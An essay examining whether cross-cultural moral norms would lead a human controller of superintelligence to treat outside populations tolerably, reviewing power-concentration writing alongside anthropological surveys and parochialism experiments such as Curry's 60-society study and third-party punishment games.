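# Whether Universal Moral Norms Protect Outsiders: Care, Fairness and Reciprocity under a Human Controller of Superintelligence

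## The argument that shared values make any human controller acceptable

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or organisation at nearly every task that matters for power, such as research, weapons design, persuasion and running factories and armies. Its *controller* is the person or small group whose instructions it carries out. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar reports that many people expect the leading AI projects to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, and warns that a tiny number of people might control them with no effective oversight. A controller without a rival of similar strength could decide for the whole world who gets medicine and energy, which governments survive and who may live where.

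No ruler so far has had that much freedom, because every ruler has needed other people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate today. Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to do something on that scale has to persuade many workers that it is good, or at least acceptable. A controller would not have to persuade an AI workforce. Everyone outside the controller's circle would also lose leverage. Strikes and uprisings work when an economy needs workers and an army needs soldiers, and 80,000 Hours argues that they would be ineffective once machines did all the producing and fighting.

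Hadshar describes a fictional path to this position. A company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists do. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and executives, and Apex secures three of the nine seats. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, and the project decides, among other things, which countries receive AI assistance. Several billion people depend on the goodwill of a council on which nobody represents them.

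### Why some people would trust an ordinary human

The obvious fear is that a tyrant will control superintelligence, and 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But most people are nothing like the Khmer Rouge. Some people conclude that almost anyone would be an acceptable controller if they were neither a sadist nor a fanatic, loved their children, returned favours and hated to see a person in pain.

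Writers on AI often reach this view by comparing a human controller with an *unaligned AI*, a powerful AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that no human controls. The stock example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether humans are much safer for one another. He spends most of the essay on the worry that two people's values may agree well enough in daily life and still lead to very different worlds once a superintelligence pushes each set of values to its extreme. He then says he thinks that "tons of humans would do way better-than-paperclips", partly because they would not kill everyone. This claim is modest, because a world in which the controller's own people flourish for a million years while a neighbouring people dwindles for lack of medicine is also better than paperclips.

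Scott Alexander makes a more cheerful, half-joking case for trust in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). His readers in Silicon Valley worry that a few oligarchs will own the future and leave everyone else in a permanent underclass. Even then, he tells them, "you'll be fine", because Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. The worst case, according to Alexander, is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A small share of an enormous fortune is indeed still enormous, but the argument also depends on which oligarch is in control. By publicly promising a tenth of his wealth to people he will never meet, Amodei has already shown that his generosity reaches strangers, and few people have made that promise.

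In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he grants that people have some idea of what they would get from a human, because most humans like happiness, games, love and friendship. Much of the appeal of trusting any human controller comes from that familiarity.

### The four premises

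None of these remarks is a worked-out argument. Set out in full, the reasoning behind the trusting view runs like this:

1. Every society has norms of care, fairness and reciprocity (returning favours, and expecting others to return them).
2. Those norms protect everyone, and not only members of the holder's own group.
3. The controller would be an ordinary holder of those norms.
4. Once secure in power, the controller would act on them.

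Therefore the controller would treat every population tolerably.

"Tolerably" means only that people everywhere would be safe from attack, have enough to live on and mostly be able to carry on their own way of life. It does not require equal shares or a vote. 80,000 Hours counts almost everyone's loss of political power as a serious harm even under a benevolent dictator. A defender of the four premises can agree and still hold that life would be bearable.

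Anybody who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise lets the argument apply to a controller from any country. Davidson and 80,000 Hours both object to the third, because the people who seize power may well be worse than average. Granting it anyway is useful, because it shows how much would still be in doubt if the world got lucky with its controller.

On the fourth premise, 80,000 Hours gives two reasons why secure power might make a ruler milder. AI could create so much wealth that most people might live better than the richest do now, if the powerful chose to allow it. And autocrats torture dissidents and censor newspapers partly to hold on to power, so a leader who could never lose it would have no rational need to do either, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons especially compelling, and it adds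 that a ruler whom nobody can remove has no incentive to go on serving anyone else's interests. Together, these effects would leave the controller to act on their own moral outlook rather than from fear or need. A defender of the argument can welcome this, since under premise 3 that outlook is decent, but how outsiders are treated then depends heavily on whether it covers them.

### Held everywhere, or covering everyone

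People who make the argument rarely state premise 2, that the norms protect everyone. They can overlook it because "universal" has two meanings. A norm may be universal in *prevalence*, which is how many societies hold it, or in *scope*, which is the set of people it protects in the eyes of those who hold it.

A hypothetical town in a dry valley gets its water from one reservoir, and each household may draw twelve buckets a day. Wardens keep the tally, neighbours report cheats, and in the last drought the mayor paid the same fine as everyone else for taking a thirteenth. An hour's walk down the valley is a village whose wells are failing. The reservoir is full this year and the surplus evaporates, but the townspeople have never thought that the rule about buckets has anything to do with the village. They aren't hypocrites. They keep their rule more strictly than most people keep theirs, but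 they learned it as a rule about households in the town.

An anthropologist who found a norm of fairness in every society she visited would know that the norm is widespread, but not whom it covers. Imagine a hundred societies that each divide food fairly among their own members and give none to strangers. All of them have a norm of fair division, but members of one society can't expect food from any of the others.

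Published claims about shared morality are mostly about how widespread moral rules are. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, who led a survey of moral rules in 60 societies, says, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (quoted by the journalist Jenny Anderson in *These seven moral rules unite human beings, according to research*, 2019). One of his seven rules is "Help your group", and in the same article he calls humans a very tribal species, "quick to divide into us and them". A moral code shared by all humanity can still include a duty for each person to look after their own group.

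Norms that protect only a society's own members do less damage when many societies hold power. If each society takes care of its own members and no others, everyone in a functioning society still has somebody to look after them. Kenyans do not depend on Norwegians caring about them. Under a single controller this fails, because only the controller's norms have power behind them, and most of humanity is outside the society that taught the controller those norms. Caring only for one's own society, which is fairly harmless when everybody does it and nobody dominates, could therefore become dangerous without anyone's character getting worse.

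A defender can reply that the controller's concern would widen once the controller had everything. Carlsmith considers the hope that, although many people want good things mainly for themselves, their family and their local community, those wants would perhaps "saturate". Once the people close to the controller had all they could use, more impartial values would govern the rest. He also considers the hope that people who reflect for long enough will converge on similar values. He regards both as convenient empirical hypotheses that still need a defence. Both may be true, and saturation is plausible for a controller who cares a little about outsiders. But it would not help outsiders whom the controller does not care about at all or would like to see brought low.

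### Outsiders, and what a controller might do to them

An *in-group* is the people someone counts as "us", and an *out-group* is a group they count as "them". Neither has to be a nation. *The value of moral diversity*, a post from the research organisation Forethought, says that a handful of people who seize power together are likely to be "a close-knit coordinated group from a similar background", such as employees of one AI laboratory. Ten such colleagues might have nearly the same in-group and out-groups, whereas ten people drawn at random from the world's population would probably come from several continents and follow several religions, and each would find members of some out-group among the other nine.

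*Parochialism* means applying a moral norm more strongly to one's own group than to others, as the townspeople do with their water. *Universalism* means treating strangers the same as members of one's own group. Most people are presumably somewhere in between. The *weight on outsiders* is how much an outsider's welfare counts to the person deciding, if an insider's counts as 1. A universalist gives outsiders a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.01, the decider would rather save one insider than ninety-nine outsiders, but would still save the ninety-nine if doing so barely burdened the insiders. At 0, the decider would not save them even then. Below 0, the decider counts outsiders' suffering as a gain.

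In-group favouritism and out-group hostility can look alike. *In-group favouritism* is giving more help or trust to one's own group with no wish to hurt others. *Out-group hostility* is a willingness to give something up in order to make another group worse off. If the townspeople spent a week filling in the village's wells, that would be hostility, because their fondness for one another would not explain it.

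What happens to the outsiders is separate from the motive. *Neglect* is leaving people without help that one could easily give, and *harm* is actively making them worse off. The town neglects the village when it lets surplus water evaporate. It would harm the village if it dug a channel that drained the stream the villagers fish in. It might do so out of hatred, or only because it wanted a bigger reservoir and didn't think about the villagers. Harm without hostility matters here because a controller with vast projects would want land, energy and minerals in places where other people live. Neglect can be just as deadly. If a controller's superintelligence produced a cheap cure for malaria and the controller gave it only to fellow citizens, people elsewhere who could easily have been saved would go on dying.

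Outsiders also differ in how the controller's group regards them:

- *Foreign* populations are people elsewhere with whom the controller's group has no particular quarrel. The village with the failing wells is one. They have most to fear from neglect, and from harm as a by-product of something the controller wants.
- *Rival* populations are people whom the controller's group sees as competitors or enemies, because of a past war, a disputed border or a struggle for the same position in the world. To many in the controller's group a rival's loss may look like a benefit, or like safety, and reciprocity itself can turn against rivals, since a norm of returning good for good often comes with one of returning injury for injury.
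- *Stigmatized* populations are people whom the controller's group regards as tainted, inferior or dangerous, whatever they have actually done. They may be a caste, an ethnic or sexual minority, or people with a feared disease. They often live inside the same borders and hold the same passport as the controller.

One population can fall under more than one of these headings, as when a government treats a minority at home as the agent of an enemy abroad. A controller might also be generous to one kind of outsider and pitiless to another. In the valley example, the town might send water down to the village and still refuse to let a family of tanners draw from the reservoir beside everyone else. The tanners have lived inside the walls for as long as anyone can remember, but the townspeople think their trade is unclean.

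## What surveys of moral norms across societies found

The trusting argument begins with the claim that every society has norms of care, fairness and reciprocity. The most direct test of such a claim is the survey of 60 societies behind Oliver Scott Curry's remark about a common moral code. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) examined whether people everywhere approve of the same seven kinds of behaviour, which they chose using a theory of what morality is for.

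### Morality as cooperation

The theory concerns situations in which everyone can gain by working together, which game theorists call non-zero-sum games. Human ancestors lived in social groups for some 50 million years, long enough to evolve instincts for cooperating, and people have since added rules and institutions. Curry and colleagues hold that morality consists of all these instincts, rules and institutions for solving problems of cooperation.

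Different problems have different solutions, so there should be several kinds of moral rule. Genes for helping relatives can spread because relatives carry copies of the same genes, and people praise those who look after their family. People who act together do better with shared customs and a way of telling who belongs, so they value loyalty to the group. Exchanges of favours collapse if some people take and never give, so people value reciprocity. The other four rules settle quarrels over food, land or mates without a destructive fight. Rivals can judge each other's strength, which makes bravery admirable in the stronger and deference admirable in the weaker. They can divide what they are quarrelling over, which is fairness, although in the theory the shares follow each side's bargaining power. Or they can leave it with whoever had it first, which is respect for property.

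A rule can support cooperation within one society without protecting anyone outside it. Curry and colleagues do allow for wider duties, since they expect people to condemn cooperation that damages some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. A defender of the trusting argument might say that a controller who let a foreign people starve would also be damaging a larger cooperation. But the controller would first have to see those people as possible partners, and someone with millions of AI workers may not need any.

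### Sixty societies

Curry and colleagues drew their evidence from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of particular peoples). They used a random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world, including the Maasai, the Serbs, the Copper Inuit and the Koreans. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and a trained ethnographer had lived in each one for more than a year and knew the language. A search for passages about ethics produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704.

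Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three resolved their disagreements through discussion. They ended with 962 moral judgements, and the behaviour was judged good in 961 of them. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

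The table gives the number of societies in which the coders found approval of each behaviour, with some of the examples in their codebook.

| Behaviour | Examples in the codebook | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative; siding with relatives in a dispute; avenging a relative's death | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Working in a team; favouring members of the group; going to war to defend it | 44 |
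| Reciprocity | Returning a favour; paying a debt; taking revenge for an injury | 43 |
| Bravery | Courage, especially in battle; running risks to help others | 32 |
| Respect for superiors | Obedience to those higher up; deference to elders | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Sharing spoils equally or by effort; compromising over a border | 9 |
| Respecting property | Not stealing; not trespassing | 54 |

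No society condemned any of the seven. The coders found evidence for only 4.4 of them in the average society, but Curry and colleagues explain most of the gaps well. Ethnographers were not trying to list each people's morals, and the coders found more of the seven in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. The near-unanimity is slightly weaker evidence than it first seems, because the coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and such phrases already sound approving. Even so, if several of these societies had despised people who returned favours, somebody would probably have recorded it.

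So the survey supports the first premise well on reciprocity. But reciprocity includes returning injuries as well as kindnesses, and Curry and colleagues note that the positive kind was relatively rare in their material. The survey gives much less support for fairness and care, the other two norms in the premise.

### Favouring one's own as a virtue

The codebook is the important part of the paper for someone worried about outsiders. Its entries under "helping group members" include giving them preferential treatment, siding with them in a dispute and going to war in their defence. A paragraph praising any of these counted as another instance of shared human morality. The property rule is limited by its wording, which forbids stealing "from your group at least".

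Two further entries bear on rival populations. The first is revenge, which Curry and colleagues class as reciprocity. Earlier surveys they review found that 48 of 80 societies prescribed taking revenge, and that 90 of 168 regarded vengeance by a whole kin group as legitimate, with 38 treating it as a duty. The second is "corporate responsibility", the rule that people must answer for what other members of their family or group have done. People who follow that rule at home may easily apply it abroad and hold every member of a rival nation responsible for an old massacre.

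The paper doesn't break down the 127 paragraphs on group loyalty by example, so it doesn't show how many praised war or favouritism and how many praised helping to build a neighbour's house. Some entries in the codebook extend beyond the group. The coders counted respect for "peers and rivals" and compromise over a territorial border, which presumably involves two groups. But the codebook treats loyalty and favouritism as good wherever they appear, and it has no category for what was owed to outsiders.

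Older studies hint that loyalty declines with social distance. In the reviews that Curry and colleagues cite, loyalty to the local community was moderate or stronger in 77 of 83 societies, loyalty to the wider society was moderate or stronger in 60 of 84, and loyalty to the ethnic group was middling or stronger in 45 of 86. The last figure comes from a different researcher using a different scale, so the decline is only suggestive. All three figures also measure attachment to a group people belong to. Curry and colleagues' supplement also summarises Edvard Westermarck's *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906), which found bans on killing and theft, and approval of charity and mutual aid, in all societies. Westermarck attributed some of the remaining differences to "extended circles", meaning that some peoples applied much the same rules to more people.

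### Whom the sharing was for

Fairness appeared in only nine societies because the coders accepted a case only if dividing something had settled or prevented a quarrel. The third coder at first counted sharing of any kind, and marked 148 paragraphs as showing fairness where Curry and Mullins saw none. Agreement on this category was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect.

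Ethnographers recorded plenty of praise for sharing and generosity, and plenty of scorn for the stingy. But Curry and colleagues explain in a footnote that they often could not code this material, because it was hard to tell whether the sharing was "directed at kin, group members, friends, or people in general". Leaving it out made sense for their theory, since helping a brother and helping a friend solve different problems. But generosity helps a population outside the controller's group only if it extends to people in general, and the ethnographies often don't record whether it does.

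The count of nine is probably too low, because the coders' definition of fairness covered only one kind of behaviour, while there are many ways to help a relative. Curry and colleagues conjecture that fairness and returned favours were rarer than duties to family, group and chiefs because people in these societies may have had more to do with kin, neighbours and superiors than with "anonymous, mobile strangers of equal status". They say this needs testing. If it is right, people develop rules for dealing with strangers when they deal with them regularly.

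Care in general is not one of the seven categories. Moral foundations theory, a rival account associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, has care as one of its five basic concerns, but Curry and colleagues reject that category as too generic because it combines kinds of helping that have different origins. They may be right about the origins. But their survey has a good deal on caring for frail relatives and nothing on caring for frail foreigners, so it doesn't test the norm that the trusting argument relies on most, a concern for anyone who is suffering.

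Curry and colleagues mention hospitality among the moral matters they found in the ethnographies but did not code. Rules about feeding and sheltering guests are perhaps the norms in that archive most likely to protect outsiders. Counting them might also have given the universalist reading some support, although a guest is usually a single traveller in the host's presence.

### Harm, and what the critics wrote

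*Current Anthropology* printed comments from other scholars alongside the survey. The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that morality covers more than cooperation. His intuition is that anyone who walked up to a person in any community in the world and punched them in the face would have a lot to answer for. He reports that even the youngest babies researchers can test see such attacks as wrong.

A rule against hitting people that had nothing to do with cooperation would be very good for outsiders. In Bloom's example, however, the victim belongs to the community that judges the act, and the attacker comes from elsewhere. The villagers' anger on their neighbour's behalf doesn't show how they would judge that neighbour for hitting someone in another village.

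Curry and colleagues reply that people don't condemn harm as such. They predict that people will condemn harm that wrecks cooperation, such as battery, and approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment or self-defence. They expect people to judge harm neutral in contests that one side must lose, including some conflicts between groups ("all's fair in love and war"). They have not tested this, and they limit it to "some aspects" of such conflicts. Still, the leading theorists of a shared human morality expect that morality to treat some attacks on outsiders as neutral.

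Curry and colleagues similarly suggest that avoiding people out of disgust may acquire moral force where it helps to solve a problem of cooperation. Their possible examples include expelling heretics and keeping one's distance from "unclean" castes, which resembles the treatment of the tanners in the valley town. They are explaining these attitudes, not endorsing them, but if they are right, stigma can come from the same source as loyalty and fair dealing.

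The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argue that people who accept the same norm can still disagree about what it requires. They describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a joint reward and then chose how to split it. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the reward in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares fairer. Curry and colleagues accept that people prefer whichever cooperative arrangement benefits them most. In ordinary life the other side can argue back, but a controller who sincerely believed in fairness could choose the version that suited the controller's own people, and nobody else could insist on a different one.

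The philosopher David Wong doubts that every serious conflict between values has one correct resolution, and thinks societies may well differ in how much they stress personal autonomy relative to duties to family, the group or even humanity at large. The survey could not measure such differences because the coders recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or which value took priority when two conflicted. The coders did find 18 further cases of conflict, nine of them between family and group. None was between a duty to one's group and a duty to outsiders, and the survey had no category for duties to outsiders.

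### Counting words in 256 societies

Reading by hand is slow, and the archive covers far more than 60 societies, so in *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used word-counting software. For each of the seven values, they made one list of words for upholding it and one for violating it. They started with their own and colleagues' suggestions, added related words from a lexical database and removed mistakes. The group-loyalty list includes "alliance", "guilds" and "shared fate", and the fairness list includes "equal share" and "split the difference". The software calculates the percentage of a paragraph's words that belong to each list. They ran it on 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies, 196 of which were not in the first survey.

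When the scores were converted into estimates of whether each value was present, group loyalty appeared in 90% of the societies, family values in 80%, reciprocity in 74% and fairness in 47%. The share of moral words varied only slightly between regions, and between herders, farmers and hunter-gatherers.

These percentages are too high, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. On the paragraphs that people had already coded, the program was right about 80% of the time, but mostly because it correctly found nothing. Human readers had found 138 paragraphs praising help for family; the program caught 110 of them and wrongly flagged 469 others. It found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while the readers had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably errs by about the same amount on the new societies, so the true figures there should resemble those from the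 hand-coded survey. That inference is fair and gives the first premise some extra support, though less than one might expect from a survey of 256 societies.

Word counts cannot show whom a norm covers. The program can't distinguish praise from blame, so a passage calling it good to help one's family gets the same score as one calling it bad. It also can't tell who is included, so "travellers get an equal share" and "travellers never get an equal share" would both count towards fairness. The archive describes each society as a whole, and Alfano and colleagues note that it cannot show how values differ between ethnic majorities and minorities. The scores would therefore not show whether a despised caste thought its neighbours' fairness a sham.

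Some of the passages that Alfano and colleagues reread show whom a norm covers. Among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". On Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, when youths raided another village's gardens, their relatives saw it as a good joke and proof of courage. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as bravery outweighing property. That fits the Greek shepherds they also cite, who admired a thief clever enough not to be caught, even when he stole from them. A simpler explanation for the Bedouin and Wogeo cases is that the rule against theft did not cover those victims.

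A newer tool has the same limitation. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the word lists from passages that a large crowd of readers had marked up. The new lists should produce fewer false matches, but they rest on the same theory, which sorts norms by the type of cooperation and takes no account of who benefits.

### In-group bias as a human universal

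The anthropologist Donald Brown had drawn up a longer and looser list decades earlier. His book *Human Universals* (1991) described an imaginary "Universal People" with all the traits he believed every society shares. He recalls supplying a very slightly modified list for Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (Brown, 2017, *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*). That version includes empathy, hospitality, admiration for generosity, a concept of fairness and a ban on murder, but also ethnocentrism, nepotism, in-group bias and "moral sentiments, limited effective range of" (Brown, 2002, *Human Universals*).

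Anyone who cites the first half of that list as evidence of universal decency has to accept the second half too, since Brown gives the same kind of evidence for both. That evidence is weak. Curry and colleagues point out that the 1991 book contains no data and treat its claims as hypotheses, and Brown (2004) concedes in *Human universals, human nature & human culture* that the sampling behind most claims of universality has not been rigorous. He still counts ethnocentrism among the traits found in every people on record, and suggests that modern nationalism and racism may be overgrown forms of a bias that operated on a much smaller scale for many millennia.

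Brown also distinguishes the features of a culture that its people consciously recognise from those that exist without their noticing, as every language has a grammar whether or not its speakers have the idea of one. In-group bias might be a feature of the second kind, a habit that people fall into while believing that they should treat everyone alike. Outsiders could then hope to appeal to the controller's conscience. But coders using Curry's codebook were looking for favouritism that people call good, which raises the possibility that a controller would think it right to put their own people first and so have no guilty conscience to appeal to.

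The surveys provide good evidence for one part of the argument for trusting a human controller, that some moral norms are very widespread, but almost none that those norms protect everyone. The shared values also include preference for one's own group, so a controller could favour one people over all others without departing from them.

### Looking for scope in stories and books

Some researchers have tried to measure how far people's moral concern extends. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, had people judge wrongs committed far away. The economist Michael Jetter compared how often texts use words for a morality that covers everyone and words for loyalty to a community. The language of reason, which some people credit with widening moral concern, was associated with more of both kinds of words. Religious language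 was associated with fewer words for communal loyalty. Jetter doubts the popular claim that moral universalism has been expanding.

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Benjamin Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial peoples. Universalist values were more prominent in the stories of peoples who used money and traded with other communities, and comparisons between neighbouring societies provided tentative evidence that trade was part of the cause. Stories are only indirect evidence of how people treat foreigners, but the result fits Curry's conjecture about strangers, and it shows that the scope of moral norms varies between societies even if the basic norms do not. It is mildly encouraging about a controller from a country with a long history of commerce. In the theory Enke tested, people who live by trade come to hold universalist values for their own sake, so a controller might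 keep them after no longer needing to trade.

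## Whether wrongs done to outsiders are judged less wrong

Psychologists have studied the scope of moral norms more directly than is possible with folklore, by describing a wrong and asking people to judge it. The best-known research of this kind seems at first to support the trusting argument.

### Turiel's test

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel set out to show that young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that young children see every rule as something adults impose and enforce. In Turiel's account, conventions help a group to coordinate, and the group can change them. Moral rules deal with harm, justice and rights, and he wrote that they are "universally applicable in that they apply to everyone in similar circumstances".

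According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel's test begins with a short story in which, say, one child pushes another off a swing. The experimenter asks whether that was wrong. If the child says yes, the experimenter asks whether it would still be wrong if the head teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at a school in another country. In many studies from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, most children were answering as Turiel predicted by the time they turned four. They said hitting and stealing are wrong even at a school with no rule against them, usually because somebody gets hurt, but they thought it wrong to call a teacher by her first name only where a rule forbade it.

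Premise 2 of the trusting argument would not follow even if adults think about harm in the same way, because Turiel's questions are about whom a rule binds, not whom it protects. Someone may believe that nobody in any country or century should steal from a neighbour, which is a universal rule in Turiel's sense, and still see nothing wrong with raiding the next valley.

Critics have mostly attacked a different part of the theory, the claim that moral rules always concern harm, justice or rights. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, raised an objection that matters more for outsiders. Turiel's followers had almost always asked about schoolyard wrongs. When Kelly and colleagues asked about wrongs committed by adults, such as whipping and slavery, the answers often did not fit Turiel's pattern, and some people's judgements depended on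 when the act took place or who had approved it. Defenders of Turiel's view replied that participants may have thought some of the harms were justified, as with rough military training.

### Seven societies

Fessler and colleagues therefore chose acts that hardly anyone would defend. In each of their seven stories, a man steals a stranger's money, cheats a stranger at market, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief, bribes a witness so that an innocent person takes the blame for a fight, or rapes a woman he doesn't know. Interviewers read the stories to 237 adults, who were Tsimane' and Shuar villagers in South America, Fijians on Yasawa Island, Karo Batak rice farmers in Indonesia, Sursurunga gardeners in Melanesia, villagers in western Ukraine and city-dwellers in California.

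Each person rated the act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The interviewer then asked them to rate it three more times, supposing in turn that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away, in another society.

Fessler and colleagues predicted, for evolutionary reasons, that distant wrongs would trouble people less, though not that people would approve of them. Condemning someone can start a quarrel with that person and their allies, and the reward is mostly a good reputation among the people nearby. Condemning a thief on the other side of the world does very little for the condemner's reputation. They made an exception for groups in conflict, whose members may denounce the other side's misdeeds to make their own side look better. That exception would not help a rival population, because the controller's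 group would be denouncing its members.

About 95% of the first ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad". In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval clearly softened judgements in four societies. The effects were strong in the Ukrainian village, much weaker on Yasawa, and in between among the Californians, despite the universalist language common in Western democracies.

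Some participants may have reported what people in the distant place would think rather than their own opinion. Fessler and colleagues cannot rule this out but doubt it explains the results. People commonly believe that morals have declined, so participants imagining their ancestors' views should have given stricter ratings for the past, but the ratings became milder.

### How much the judgements softened

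Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same data by counting answers. They took the cases in which someone had first called the act bad or extremely bad, and checked whether that judgement changed. Their figures for the "far away" question are in the table.

| Society | Answers that still called the act wrong | Answers that did not soften at all |
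|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 84% | 67% |
| Shuar | 92% | 75% |
| Karo Batak | 91% | 63% |
| Ukrainian village | 88% | 57% |
| Sursurunga | 98% | 82% |
| Yasawa | 83% | 73% |
| California | 89% | 80% |

Piazza and Sousa think that people sort acts into wrong and not wrong, and that a move from "extremely bad" to "bad" means little. On that view, the first column shows that people treat these wrongs as wrong everywhere. Even by the stricter measure in the second column, most answers did not become less severe. They argue that if evolution had made human moral judgement parochial, most answers in most places should have done so.

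Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that their theory predicts a tendency for people to soften their judgments, not that a majority will. They argued that people have many reasons to repeat their first answer, including the wish to appear consistent, so the relevant evidence is the direction of change among those who do change their answer. By their count, participants who softened their judgment outnumbered those who hardened it by more than eleven to one when the act was far away, more than nine to one when it was long ago, and more than four to one when an authority approved. They also reran the analysis with only two categories, wrong and not wrong, as Piazza and Sousa preferred, and still found parochialism in six of the seven societies.

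Those ratios may overstate the imbalance. Piazza and Sousa report that, among answers that stayed on the "wrong" side, 16% softened and 10% hardened, averaged over the three questions. Adding the roughly one answer in ten that changed to "not wrong" gives about three softened answers for each hardened one. Softening was more common in both studies, and the gap between their ratios may be partly because Fessler and colleagues counted participants and averaged across societies, while Piazza and Sousa counted answers.

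The two sides disagree about how evolution shaped moral judgement, but their findings are compatible. Piazza and Sousa have shown that people rarely excuse a flagrant wrong merely because it happened abroad, so an adult chosen at random from any of these places would very probably call a far-off rape or robbery wrong. Fessler and colleagues have shown that distance makes a minority of people somewhat more lenient and very few stricter. They add that some individuals may be staunch universalists. If one of them became the controller, the world would have much less to fear than the averages suggest.

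*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The researchers gave six of the seven stories to 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, who rated the acts on a nine-point scale where 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 meant "neither good nor bad". When the act was set in a distant society, the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul. Both increases are statistically reliable, but the averages stayed well inside the bad half of the scale. The researchers also varied the order of the three extra questions, which the 2015 study had kept fixed, so the order is unlikely to explain the result.

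People in all these interviews could condemn a distant crime without giving anything up. Fessler and colleagues expect people to discriminate more when they have to give something up to punish a distant wrongdoer, though their interviews could not test this. They also warn that moral parochialism can underlie indifference to genocide elsewhere. A controller may sincerely rate a foreign massacre as very bad and still not think it worth the effort to stop.

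### Changing the victim

The "far away" question placed both the thief and the person he robbed in another society, so participants were judging foreigners who wronged each other. Outsiders under a controller would worry more about what the controller's own people might do to them, but none of the seven stories specified that the victim belonged to another group. The question also combined physical and social distance. Researchers still do not know how each kind shapes people's sense of what they owe to others, according to *Does Distance Matter?*, a study of judgements about obligation.

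Several of the original victims were strangers, and nearly everyone condemned robbing or raping them. That is some evidence that the norms protect people beyond friends and family. But a stranger at the local market may still belong to the same group as the people judging.

Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) varied the group of the wrongdoer, the victim and the person judging, in an experiment with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. They used a *third-party punishment game*, in which a bystander can pay to punish someone for treating another person unfairly. It has three anonymous players, who know only one another's clans:

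1. Player A receives 10 kina, the national currency, and decides how much to give to player B, who has no say.
2. Player C, the bystander, receives 5 kina and may spend none, one or two of them on punishing A. Every kina C spends takes three from A.
3. Before learning what A did, C states how much to spend for each gift A could have made, from nothing to all ten.
4. The experimenter applies C's choice for the gift that A really made, and pays the players.

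If A keeps everything and C spends two kina to punish A, A ends up with four kina, C with three and B with nothing. Punishing costs C money and earns B none, so C has no financial reason to do it. All three players might belong to one clan, or any two might belong to one clan and the third to another.

*Social Identity and Punishment* (Butler, Conzo and Leroch, 2014) reports as its main finding that the victim's group matters most. Bystanders punished stingy players much more severely when the victim came from the bystander's own clan, whichever clan the stingy player belonged to. This pattern fits in-group favouritism better than hostility, because bystanders were protecting their own people rather than targeting members of the other clan. But victims from the other clan got much less protection from the same unfairness.

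Players in A's role expected leniency from a bystander of their own clan, and they broke the norm of sharing more often when they had one. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that, with no threat of punishment, A would still have given 57% of the average gift when A and B came from the same clan, but only 20% when they came from different clans. On this estimate, most of the fairness shown to outsiders was a response to the threat of punishment, and nobody could punish a controller. This is one experiment with small sums and two clans, but it casts doubt on premise 4, that a secure controller would go on acting on decent norms, at least where outsiders are concerned.

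Most later experiments with this kind of game have produced broadly similar results. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists five, including the one in Papua New Guinea, in which bystanders punished most harshly when an outsider had wronged a member of their own group. In other designs, people sometimes punish wrongdoers from their own group more heavily. The paper's own experiment found this among Gitanos, the Roma of Spain, when they played in mixed groups.

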